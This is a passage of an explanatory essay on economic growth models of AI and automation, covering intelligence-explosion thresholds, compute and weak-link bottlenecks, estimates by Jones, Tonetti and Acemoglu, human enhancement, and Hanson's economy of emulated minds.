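Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI is already good enough at research to keep its own progress accelerating without more people or computers. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Raising the index by one point requires software that is roughly 15% more efficient. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so 15% more efficiency requires 15% more effort. Without more people or computers, each point must therefore raise research productivity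 by at least 15% to supply the extra effort needed for the next.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents. That is below the threshold, though the figure has been rising. The conclusion could easily be wrong. One estimate they cite is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would then fall to about 7%, which AI has already passed. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI researchers, and this is one of the main figures Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish.

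Even a confirmed acceleration in AI might not show up in gross world product. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad abilities that raise economic output. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, coding and making algorithms more efficient. It could become superhuman at improving its own software while remaining mediocre at running a hospital. The economic feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe would then be weak, even though the technological feedback was strong.

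### Experiments and waiting

Researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) therefore make research effort depend on both thinking and experimental computing. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, a fixed stock of computers caps research effort, however many machine researchers there are. Near that cap, the equation behaves as it does with a fixed number of people, and growth runs away only if β is negative.

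Their attempt to estimate this elasticity was inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. It still could if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Clever machine researchers might get better at learning from small experiments, but the value of some inventions only becomes clear at large scale.

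Ord also objects that the equations let every improvement feed back instantly. In reality, a developer has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and he proves that growth can't reach a singularity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

Suppose that each generation adds the square of the current level, so that A becomes A + A². Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each generation takes a fixed time, the level never reaches infinity, whereas the corresponding equation with continuous feedback reaches it after one generation. But if that fixed time is three months, the level grows about 3.3 million-fold in 15 months, which would feel much the same as infinite growth to anyone living through it.

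Large training runs now take three months or more, whereas the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation takes about two weeks. Developers could manage several doublings in one generation, or keep improving the same model without retraining it, but neither removes the delay. Ord thinks growth would probably speed up while AI replaced slow human steps, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the generation time could shrink no further, and finally level off. This seems a more realistic reading of the six-year simulation than infinite output. Ord also warns that a measured return above 1 can't confirm that a singularity is coming, because a singularity depends on returns at levels of technology that nobody has reached.

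### A singularity from data

Growth can run away even without researchers. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve by learning from data that the economy produces. For example, recordings of how people handle legal cases or drive cars help train machines to do the same. More production creates more data, which makes machines more productive and lets them take over more tasks.

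If the number of machines is fixed, this produces only finite growth, and the last tasks pass to machines very slowly. The result changes when people invest part of output in more machines. Output is approximately AK, as in the earlier model of full automation, but A now rises with output, say as Y^ω. Growth from investment is then

sY^ω − δ

in suitable units, with s and δ again standing for the rates of investment and wear. For any ω above 0, growth accelerates to a singularity, provided that it is positive to begin with. Data can have steeply diminishing returns, because the growing stock of machines makes up for them.

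Even if growth reaches a singularity in finite time, it may take many years. In the earlier economy, s is 25%, δ is 5% and A starts at a third. If ω is 0.1, output has to rise about a thousandfold for A to double, which takes about a century, and the singularity comes after 165 years. The proof also assumes that data never lose their value and that machines with enough data can do any task. It shows that a singularity is possible without a research sector, but Farboodi and colleagues don't estimate when one would happen.

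### Could enhanced people feed the loop?

The idea production function does not depend on who does the research. R could rise because AI systems multiply, more people become scientists, or an implant makes each scientist more productive. In principle, enhanced people could therefore contribute to the feedback loop.

But they would have to keep improving. An implant that doubled every researcher's output once would double the speed of progress, but the percentage growth rate would then start falling again, as it does with any fixed workforce and a positive β. To sustain the feedback loop, better technology would have to keep making researchers more productive. With λ = 1 and the values of β above, each doubling of chip performance would have to make enhanced chip researchers at least 15% more productive, beyond the help they already get from better computers. Each doubling of software efficiency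 would have to double software researchers' productivity. AI meets this condition almost automatically, because the same hardware can run more copies of more efficient software, and the same could be true of brain emulations.

The published calibrations are based on tokens, AI training costs and the share of research that AI systems do. None estimates how much an implant would add to a scientist's work. Chan and colleagues mention brain-computer interfaces only in a note, where they speculate that AI might help develop interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster. They suggest this as a way for people to adapt to an intelligence explosion, not as a cause of one.

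## What could keep growth slow even if most work is automated?

When machines do most of the work, the few tasks they do badly can still hold back the whole economy. Economists call such tasks weak links or bottlenecks. Michael Kremer modeled the idea in 1993, partly inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals had turned brittle in the cold.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, reports their finding that machines able to invent things could in principle produce a singularity, but that the sectors hardest to improve would keep growth bounded. As easy sectors become more productive, their products get cheaper, and a growing share of spending goes to the harder sectors. The three economists also noted that growth could still explode if AI took over all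 production of goods and ideas.

### What infinite software would be worth

Suppose a firm has to complete several tasks, one after another, for every unit it sells. If software takes 2% of the total time, infinitely fast software saves that 2%, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) uses the same figure for the whole economy. Software is about 2% of US output, so infinite software would make Americans "just 2% richer".

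Adding up times in this way amounts to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general rule. If the tasks that earn a share s of income become infinitely productive, and the output of all other tasks stays the same, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity between tasks and is below 1. The table applies the rule to three cases.

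| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

The rule understates the gains because it assumes the displaced office workers stay idle. In the second row, other labour also earns a third of income. If the office workers moved into those jobs and did them equally well, they would double the labour there, and output at σ = 0.3 would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Even that gain is modest given infinite productivity. In the third row, where machines do nearly everything, the gain depends heavily on σ.

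Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model σ has to be lower than that elasticity because firms can also move tasks from people to machines. They also cite the share of US business income paid to computers, which fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. With an elasticity above 1, cheaper computers should have earned a larger share. But the share rose in the late 1990s, when chip prices were falling fastest, so it must also depend on how many new uses firms find for computers. Its later fall is therefore only moderate evidence about σ.

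### How much past growth came from automation?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gains come later because the machine keeps improving, while a worker would have improved very little.

To test this on US history, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over. For each industry, they asked it for at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did in various years. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, and they infer that machines improved at their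 tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

They then imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 but firms never gave them a new kind of task. The share of income going to machines would have shrunk as they improved, and the remaining human tasks would have limited output. Productivity, meaning output beyond what more capital and labour can explain, actually grew by 1.2% a year. Without further automation, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened.

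The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to 57% with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134% with σ at 0.5, which means that productivity would have declined without further automation. If ChatGPT overestimated the speed of automation by a factor of two, machines improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and Jones and Tonetti give no percentage for that case. In the January version of the paper, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. That version attributed essentially all productivity growth since 1950 to automation, whereas Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. The calculation also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly if nobody could use them for anything new. These estimates support the conclusion that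 automation mattered a great deal, but they don't establish how much.

### Slow growth until 2075, or infinite income by 2060

Jones and Tonetti put these estimates into a growth model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one projection, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. In the other, machines in every industry improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

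If a few tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. Enhancing those people would be one way to raise that rate. In the slow projection, the economy looks almost the same for 75 years whether or not any such tasks exist, so we couldn't tell from growth statistics alone which future we were in.

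The numbers have changed since that March 2026 version. In slides from May, Jones gives 2.6%, up from 2.5% in the March paper, and puts incomes in 2060 at 15% above trend. The fast projection now reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor, a blog that examined the newer version in July, reports an elasticity of 0.2, down from the 0.5 that Jones and Tonetti used in January and the 0.3 they used in March. A lower elasticity should make growth slower, so other inputs have presumably changed too.

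Neither projection describes the present economy very well. The fast one starts with growth above 4% in 2020, a rate the US economy has rarely reached this century. The slow one treats AI as one more step in a long series, but AI could easily be a bigger step than the earlier ones.

Charles Jones takes both possibilities seriously in a summer 2026 essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet didn't change that rate, and he suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. AI might do the same for a while. But he expects it to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Jones also warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but not the harm, because someone can damage the whole chain by breaking a single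 link, for example by hacking the financial system.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu made a much lower estimate, that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He multiplied the share of tasks that firms could profitably automate in that time, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%, which gives a total gain of roughly 0.7% over ten years. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as much.

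Acemoglu left out AI's effect on science because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years. That assumption now looks wrong, at least at AI companies such as Anthropic, where AI completes a sizeable share of the research. The economic data are less clear. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas originally wrote that the gains seen in studies of individual workers weren't showing up in national statistics. In March 2026, those statistics were revised sharply upward, which he reads as a sign that the gains have begun to appear. So Acemoglu's figure is probably too low, but even Aghion and Bunel's estimate would only raise growth from 2% to 2.7%.

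### Weak links in research

Weak links also limit how much AI can speed up research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress if its machines became infinitely good at what they already do. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with equipment and materials taking a third of the budget, it would progress 2.25 times as fast. This is more than the 1.5 in the table above for the same elasticity and share, because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on more people. But much of its non-human spending goes on microscopes, buildings and electricity rather than AI. If AI accounts for only half of the non-human tasks, infinitely good AI speeds up progress by just 44%.

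Progress accelerates much more when AI also takes over tasks from human researchers. Infinitely capable AI makes progress four times as fast if it does a quarter of their tasks, nine times as fast if it does half, and 225 times as fast if it does 90%. The range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If AI takes over 60% of human research tasks, a hundredfold improvement in the machines is roughly enough for a tenfold acceleration. If it takes over 80%, a tenfold improvement is enough.

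Jones takes his elasticity from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which compared research teams in hundreds of fields and found a typical value of about 0.5. But the study measured how the contributions of different people combine, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also cites his own field, economics, which hasn't advanced correspondingly faster even though a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand.

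He also describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and the slowest fields hold back the economy. An explosion in AI software is still possible, because thinking makes up most of the work there, but it is doubtful that the explosion would spread quickly to drug development. Even a modest acceleration would matter in the long run. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would rise about fiftyfold in 150 years.

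Growth could also stay slow because people or machines can divide research among themselves only so far. Some steps have to wait for the results of others, so a million extra researchers may add little. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models ignore this limit, because in those models doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Including the limit delays a technological explosion but probably doesn't prevent one.

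### How soon could machines reach the last tasks?

Jones and Tonetti say people will probably still do some tasks for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor disagrees, predicting that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. General-purpose robots would then remove labour as a weak link, σ would no longer matter for labour, and growth would reach at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI had much effect on the economy.

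The point about the data is sound, but the date of 2030 is much less secure because it assumes that progress on cognitive benchmarks will carry over to physical work. Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning. In 2005 a driverless car won a race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, but more than twenty years later machines have replaced few drivers.

*AI and Scale* (2026) studies a narrower technology, computer vision, using measured costs of training and running the systems. Training a system costs the same however much a firm uses it, so automation pays off first at large firms. The paper projects that automation will reach 23% of firms by 2035, but that these firms will employ 60% of workers. The elasticity of substitution between AI and labour starts above 1 and falls below 1 as automation spreads. If other kinds of AI follow the same path, labour will look easier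 to replace early on than it later turns out to be.

These disagreements are about facts. People can observe how quickly robots take over physical work, and economists can estimate σ better than they have. The answers would also help economists choose between models that seem to contradict each other. Davidson and colleagues get a singularity despite bottlenecks because automation advances fast enough in their simulation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reaches the opposite result by assuming that at least one essential physical task would take infinite computing power to automate, so people keep some work however many computers the economy builds.

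### Reorganising work, and what counts as a task

Businesses can try to fix their weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that research in Jones and Tonetti's model improves all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would have strong reasons to direct it at the bottlenecks. The model also assigns each task to either a person or a machine. If people and machines do the hardest tasks together, better machines would make people faster at the work that limits output. Coey says he hasn't built a model with these features, so their effect on the projections is still unknown.

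Companies can also redesign the whole process around whatever has become cheap, but this takes time. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate banking committee that US manufacturers began building factories around electric motors long before the change was complete in the 1940s. In *Workflows and Automation*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that gains may also come late because doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones, so people keep doing some tasks that a machine could already do. Automating the first few related tasks adds little to output, and automating the rest adds much more. Small gains from AI so far may therefore be a poor guide to later ones. Trammell said on the podcast Epoch After Hours that bottlenecks missing from growth models could make forecasts wrong in either direction.

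Some of the dispute is over modeling choices rather than evidence. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, all of which people have always done. They treat new methods as new ways to do old tasks, so a farmer driving a satellite-guided tractor is still tilling the soil. New tasks would be awkward for the model because each would add another link that could fail, which could reduce output. They tried a version in which people invent new kinds of goods that require new tasks, but it was far more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

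Suppose parents start teaching small children at home with an AI tutor. One economist could say that AI has automated part of the kindergarten teacher's task, and another that families have dropped that task and replaced it with a different one. They could agree on the facts and still disagree about how many weak links remain. On the second view, an elasticity measured with a fixed list of tasks reveals little about an economy that can drop tasks from the list. A robot demonstration would not settle the disagreement, but a model that allowed for both interpretations could show how much the choice between them matters.

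### Energy, land and law

Bayesian Investor expects energy to replace labour as the main weak link after 2030. AI also won't create more land or natural resources, as the blog Conversable Economist points out in a post about Charles Jones's essay. The rule for infinite software applies to these inputs too. If natural resources earned 5% of income, their supply stayed fixed, and the elasticity between them and everything else were 0.3, infinite productivity in the rest of the economy would raise output only about 3.6-fold. Trammell and Korinek's more hopeful result for land assumed an elasticity of 1, which puts no such ceiling on output.

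The supply of energy, however, can grow a great deal. Human energy use equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of oceans and deserts would allow a hundredfold increase. How long that would last depends on how fast energy use grows. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) suggests that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% a year to 15%. A hundredfold increase takes 156 years at 3% growth, 33 years at 15%, and less than 18 years at 30%. If growth continued at 30%, all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would be enough for only another 18 years.

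These totals limit how long explosive growth could last, but they are large enough for it to begin. A more immediate limit is how fast power stations, mines and chip factories can be built. If the energy supply grew by a few percent a year while AI improved much faster, energy could become the weak link that slows growth long before the economy neared any physical limit. Robots could relieve a shortage of construction workers, but they would need energy and materials too.

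Laws that require a person to do or approve a task can create a bottleneck even where AI could do the work. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote the argument that regulation might slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but that automated AI engineers would soon solve all the remaining bottlenecks. A licensing rule, however, would remain a bottleneck until lawmakers changed it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the enormous rewards will push governments to change such rules, particularly when they see other countries growing very fast. This is plausible for power stations and chip factories, which affect a country's strength, but less convincing for schools and courts, where voters may want a person in charge whatever the cost. How much such rules would slow growth depends on where they apply.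 A law that reserved refereeing for people would barely affect output, whereas one that required human inspectors to approve every stage of a new power station could limit how fast everything else grew.

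## What does a merger add to the growth models?

A merger can enter a growth model in two ways. Implants could make each person more productive, which would matter most if some essential tasks always needed people. Emulation could let firms copy workers, which would turn labour into a kind of capital.

### When people are the bottleneck

An illustration with invented numbers shows what better workers can do. Let X be the work that machines do and H the work that people do, and let output be their harmonic mean:

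Y = 2XH/(X + H)

The elasticity of substitution here is 0.5, so the scarcer kind of work limits output. If X and H both start at 1, so does output. As X grows without limit, output approaches 2H, so further growth depends on H. The table shows how fast output grows when machines improve by 30% a year and people improve by either 1% or 10%.

| Year | Output growth if people improve by 1% a year | Output growth if people improve by 10% a year |
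|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 10.1% |

At first, machines produce most of the growth in both economies. By year 20, machines do 190 times as much as at the start, but output grows only slightly faster than people improve. A merger that raised human improvement from 1% to 10% a year would therefore raise long-run growth from 1% to 10% as well.

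Sustaining an improvement of 10% a year would be hard, however, because each person would have to become 17 times as productive at the same tasks over thirty years. Explosive growth of 30% a year would require a 2,600-fold improvement over the same period. As in research, a single generation of implants wouldn't be enough. If implants doubled everyone's ability over ten years and then stopped improving, they would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards.

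The result reverses if machines can also do the human tasks. Suppose output is X + H and people still improve by 10% a year. After twenty years, people produce 3% of output, whereas in the harmonic economy their work would earn 97% of all income. By then, growth is close to 30% a year whether or not people improve. So a merger drives growth only while some essential tasks stay human and enhanced ability keeps rising.

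These two conditions are hard to meet together, because tasks usually stay with people when machines do them badly, and a merger helps people by adding the abilities of machines. Giving a kindergarten teacher instant access to a computer does little for the parts of her job that computers can't do. If an implant made her ten times as good at those parts, engineers could probably build a machine that did them without her. A merger would help most where a person and a machine can do something together that neither can do alone, or where the law reserves for people a task that machines could do.

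### Hardware, software and the limits of the brain

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, put the limits of the brain directly into a growth model. They divide production into physical action, which they call hardware, and instructions, which they call software. Muscles and machines both count as hardware, while human thought and computer programs both count as software. Output is

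Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

The first term is hardware, which consists of physical capital K and N people who each supply an amount ζ of physical labour. The second is software, where A is technological knowledge, which helps both people and programs. The average person's skill is h, the algorithms' skill is ψ, and computers make up a share χ of capital.

Knowledge can grow without limit in this model, but human skill (h) can't. Growiec and colleagues give several reasons, including mortality, diminishing returns to education and our inability to "rewire our brains". Implants would be a form of rewiring, so they would raise the ceiling on h, but they wouldn't remove it, because even a perfect mind can't do a task better than the best possible method allows. Emulated brains would count as digital software instead, because they run on computers and their number grows with the number of computers.

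To match US data from 1968 to 2019, Growiec and colleagues choose an elasticity of 0.36 between human thought and digital software, even lower than in the harmonic mean. With their values, the equation implies that unlimited digital software would have raised output by only about 12% at the average point of that period, if people and hardware had stayed the same. A merger that doubled the contribution of human thought would have raised it by 24%.

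These values are rough. Growiec and colleagues had no earlier estimates to draw on, so they picked numbers that approximately reproduced average growth, the labour share and the pay gap between mental and manual work. They also had to guess, from the kinds of jobs that used each type of equipment, how much of it was software. The data end in 2019, before programs could do much of the mental work they do now.

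In Growiec and colleagues' model, future growth depends mainly on whether some essential thinking will always need people. If it will, human thought remains the bottleneck, and growth either slows gradually or stays near 2% to 3% a year. Raising h would then speed up growth for as long as h kept rising. If software can eventually do all of it, which they think more likely, hN becomes a tiny part of the total and the economy grows as fast as computing does. They put this at 20% to 30% a year, but the figure comes from extending the past trend in computing, not from the model. A new kind of hardware, such as quantum computers, could then speed up growth again.

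Enhancement would barely matter in the fully automated economy. If computing grows by 25% a year, doubling everyone's skill delays the decline in the human share of software by about three years, and increasing it tenfold delays the decline by about ten. Growiec writes in his post *The Hardware-Software Framework* that people would find jobs only as long as they could compete with AI on price. He later began studying existential risk from AI because he came to believe that future growth will probably not benefit humanity.

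### A model with a term for augmentation

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when automation can fund itself. Workers' savings provide part of the investment needed to build more machines, so automation could undermine its own funding if it reduces workers' income too quickly. "Breakaway" is the point at which the owners of capital and of AI workers save enough to fund further automation by themselves.

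Output in their model is

Y = K^α·M^(1−α)

M = [(1−β)·a^θ·L^ρ + β·Λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where L is human labour, Λ is artificial labour and β is the share of tasks that machines do. The term a^θ measures how much AI helps people with the remaining tasks. Edhan and Hellman have ordinary AI assistance in mind, but an implant with the same effect on productivity would enter the equation in the same place.

Breakaway can come long before full automation. Suppose owners save 30% of their income and continued automation costs 20% of output. Owners then need two-thirds of all income to reach breakaway, with or without a merger, and workers could still be earning the other third.

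Augmentation matters much more for workers' income. Near full automation, total labour income is proportional to (1−β)·a^θ, multiplied by a term that depends on how much capital and labour the economy has. If that term is constant and people's share of tasks halves every five years, a^θ must double every five years, or grow by about 15% a year, to keep labour income steady. More artificial labour helps workers if its elasticity of substitution with human labour is below 1/α, which is 3 when capital earns a third of income, and hurts them if the elasticity is higher.

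Income per remaining human job can rise even while wages fall. In this model, a job stays human as long as it includes at least one essential task that machines don't do. If each job has ten essential tasks, spread at random, people keep about 40% of jobs when machines do 95% of tasks, and about 10% when machines do 99%. If people's share of tasks then falls from 1% to 0.1% while augmentation doubles a^θ and the rest of the economy stays the same, the number of human jobs falls by about 90% and total labour income by 80%, so income per remaining job doubles. But if as many people want to work as before, the wage for a given amount of work also falls by 80%, and income per job rises only because more people share each job.

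If a merger made people better at their remaining tasks, the economy would also need more artificial labour before automating another task raised output. Edhan and Hellman find, however, that automation can continue even when it lowers output, because it shifts income to owners, whose savings fund further automation. Enhanced workers could therefore lose tasks that they do better than the machines replacing them.

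People are never a strict bottleneck here, although Edhan and Hellman call the remaining tasks "human-essential". They assume that ρ is above zero, so enough artificial labour can make up for any shortage of people. If ρ were below zero, the equation would behave more like the harmonic mean, and augmentation could determine how fast the economy grows.

### An economy of copied minds

Hanson gives the most detailed account of how emulated minds, or ems, would change the economy. He argues that because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, replacing labour would matter far more than improving any one industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the first human-level machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Training would also get cheaper, because a firm could train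 a few ems intensively and copy the best one as often as it liked.

Ordinary machines take over tasks gradually because they are good at some and bad at others. An em has roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person. Once it costs less than a person in one job, it probably costs less in most others, so ems could take over most jobs suddenly.

Competition between copies then drives down wages. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run an em and employers pay $10. Anyone with spare hardware can run another copy and keep the $9 difference, so people will keep adding copies until wages fall to nearly $1. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks. Governments could prevent this by limiting copies, but he thinks they would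 need strict surveillance and worldwide cooperation.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about AI workers, whose numbers could grow faster than the supply of everything they work with.

Labour's share of income would rise in Hanson's economy but fall towards zero in Growiec's and Restrepo's, mostly because the models define labour differently. Ems are workers who earn wages, so their pay counts as labour income, while AI systems are property, so their earnings go to their owners as capital income. Biological people earn almost nothing from work in either case.

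Few people would take part in this kind of merger. Investors would copy whoever worked best, and Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of only about 1,000 people, or one in eight million. The first scans would destroy the original brains. Most ems would be temporary copies, which their makers would delete after a short task. Others would work until their minds became too inflexible, perhaps after a few centuries of experience, and then retire to run slowly on cheap hardware.

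### How fast could it grow?

Hanson thinks that making workers in factories, instead of raising and educating them, could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. Falling computer prices would add to this, as in his model of machine intelligence. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on improving computers, so their price would fall faster. None of this requires ems to be smarter than people. Running them faster adds little, because an em at a thousand times human speed costs about a thousand times as much to run.

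In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson predicts that the economy would take between a week and a month to double, on the grounds that earlier changes of era made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. This doesn't quite match his figures, because dividing the present doubling time, which he puts at about 15 years, by 60 and 250 gives three months and three weeks. In the later book, he estimates a few weeks, partly from how long today's factories take to produce their own mass. Both estimates are far shorter than the 18 months in his model of machine intelligence.

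For the economy to double every month under the Y = AK equation, it would have to produce output worth its entire capital stock every six weeks, even if people invested everything they produced and nothing wore out. In the earlier example with A at one-third, this takes three years. Very high returns might persuade people to save nearly everything, as they do in another of Hanson's models, but Sandberg notes that this result requires finely tuned values for savings and returns.

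A factory's own production speed is also a poor guide to how fast a whole economy can grow, because the economy has to duplicate its mines, power stations and transport. Epoch AI gives the example that doubling the US railway network would take enormous planning and a slow permit process, while the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years. Hanson partly answers this objection by arguing that most ems would work in virtual reality and so need little transport. Rapid growth would also favour local production and buildings that are quick to construct but less durable, though ems would still need chips and electricity.

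If energy use doubled every month along with output, it would reach a limit in about 13 months, growing from today's 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth to all of it. Hanson expects very efficient hardware, so output could grow faster than energy use. He also expects the whole em era to last only a year or two. At one doubling a month, output would still grow between 4,000-fold and 17 million-fold in that time.

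Ems could easily keep up with this growth. A typical em in Hanson's scenario runs at a thousand times human speed, so one month feels like 83 years. To that em, an economy that doubles every month would seem to grow by less than 1% a year, more slowly than ours does to us. This is the clearest case in which merging with machines would let a mind keep pace with explosive growth, though only for the copies and not for people who stayed biological.

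### Owners, and people who own nothing

Hanson expects biological people to live comfortably if they own some assets. Land and businesses that make or supply machines would gain value about as fast as the economy grew, and interest rates would be similarly high. At one doubling a month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year if the owner reinvested everything. People with no savings would have no wages to save, and the change could be over before a government had set up a new welfare system. A few people might still earn high wages by serving rich customers who preferred a human. Hanson advises holding assets that don't depend on wages.

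The owners' wealth also depends on ems respecting their property. Hanson compares biological people to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill, and argues that groups who trade and live together seldom go to war. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) are less confident that humans could keep their property when facing much more intelligent AI, noting that a two-year-old couldn't effectively assert property rights over adults.

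Even secure property might not protect people in the long run. Korinek and Stiglitz describe people competing for scarce land and energy with AI systems that keep getting cheaper to reproduce, while human biology hardly changes. Prices rise until people can no longer afford to raise enough children to replace themselves. People who own land could avoid this by keeping it, but they would be tempted to sell to AI buyers who could earn more from it. They therefore suggest limiting such sales, which would create a kind of human "reservation". The same argument would apply to ems, since they would also multiply as hardware got cheaper.

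### Objections to the em economy

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. Hanson had already granted that only a fool would confidently expect every historical pattern to continue, but he considers it just as foolish to ignore the patterns. Caplan is more convincing about the exact rate, because two past transitions and a fact about factories can't support a forecast that the economy will double in weeks. The more modest claim, that the economy would grow much faster once firms could manufacture workers, doesn't depend on the historical patterns.

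A reader of Caplan's post raised a different problem by joking that ems could triple GDP every day by selling poetry to one another. If ems make most purchases, gross world product mainly measures what ems want, and it could grow enormously without biological people getting much more of what they value.

Caplan also attacks Hanson's reassurances about poverty, though whether ems would have good lives is a separate question from whether the economy would grow. Hanson points out that almost all animals, and almost all people until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would find this comforting if their own child were to earn a subsistence wage. Hanson's better answer is that an em with a low income needn't suffer hunger, pain or disease. It might work twelve hours a day, but it could spend its free time in luxurious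 virtual surroundings.

Other critics told Hanson that nobody can foresee social change, especially among minds smarter than ours. He replies that past forecasters predicted at least the outlines of how disruptive technologies changed society. His method is also less ambitious than it sounds, because he assumes only one technology and applies standard economics and other established science to it. He assumes ems stay close to human nature because engineers wouldn't understand brains well enough to redesign them.

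A more serious difficulty is that AI may take over most jobs before ems exist. Hanson assumes that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human ability, so employers will be eager for em labour. AI now completes a sizeable share of the research at Anthropic, while nobody has emulated a human brain. If this order holds, ems would enter an economy that already has cheap, copyable workers. They could find work only where they cost less than AI or where customers wanted a human mind. Hanson's results on growth and wages would largely hold, because they require only that workers can be copied. His predictions about ems' families, careers and politics assume that workers have human minds, so they would fail.

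### Which models need a merger?

| Model | Where a merger could enter | Does fast growth need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer's and Roodman's models of past growth | Nowhere | No |
| Jones and Tonetti, with some tasks always human | Faster improvement at those tasks | Yes, or another way to keep raising human ability |
| Growiec and colleagues, partial automation | Higher human skill | Yes, but the gains end when skill reaches its ceiling |
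| Growiec and colleagues, full automation | Higher human skill, or emulations as software | No, computing sets the pace |
| Edhan and Hellman | Higher productivity in the remaining human tasks | No, but it could protect wages |
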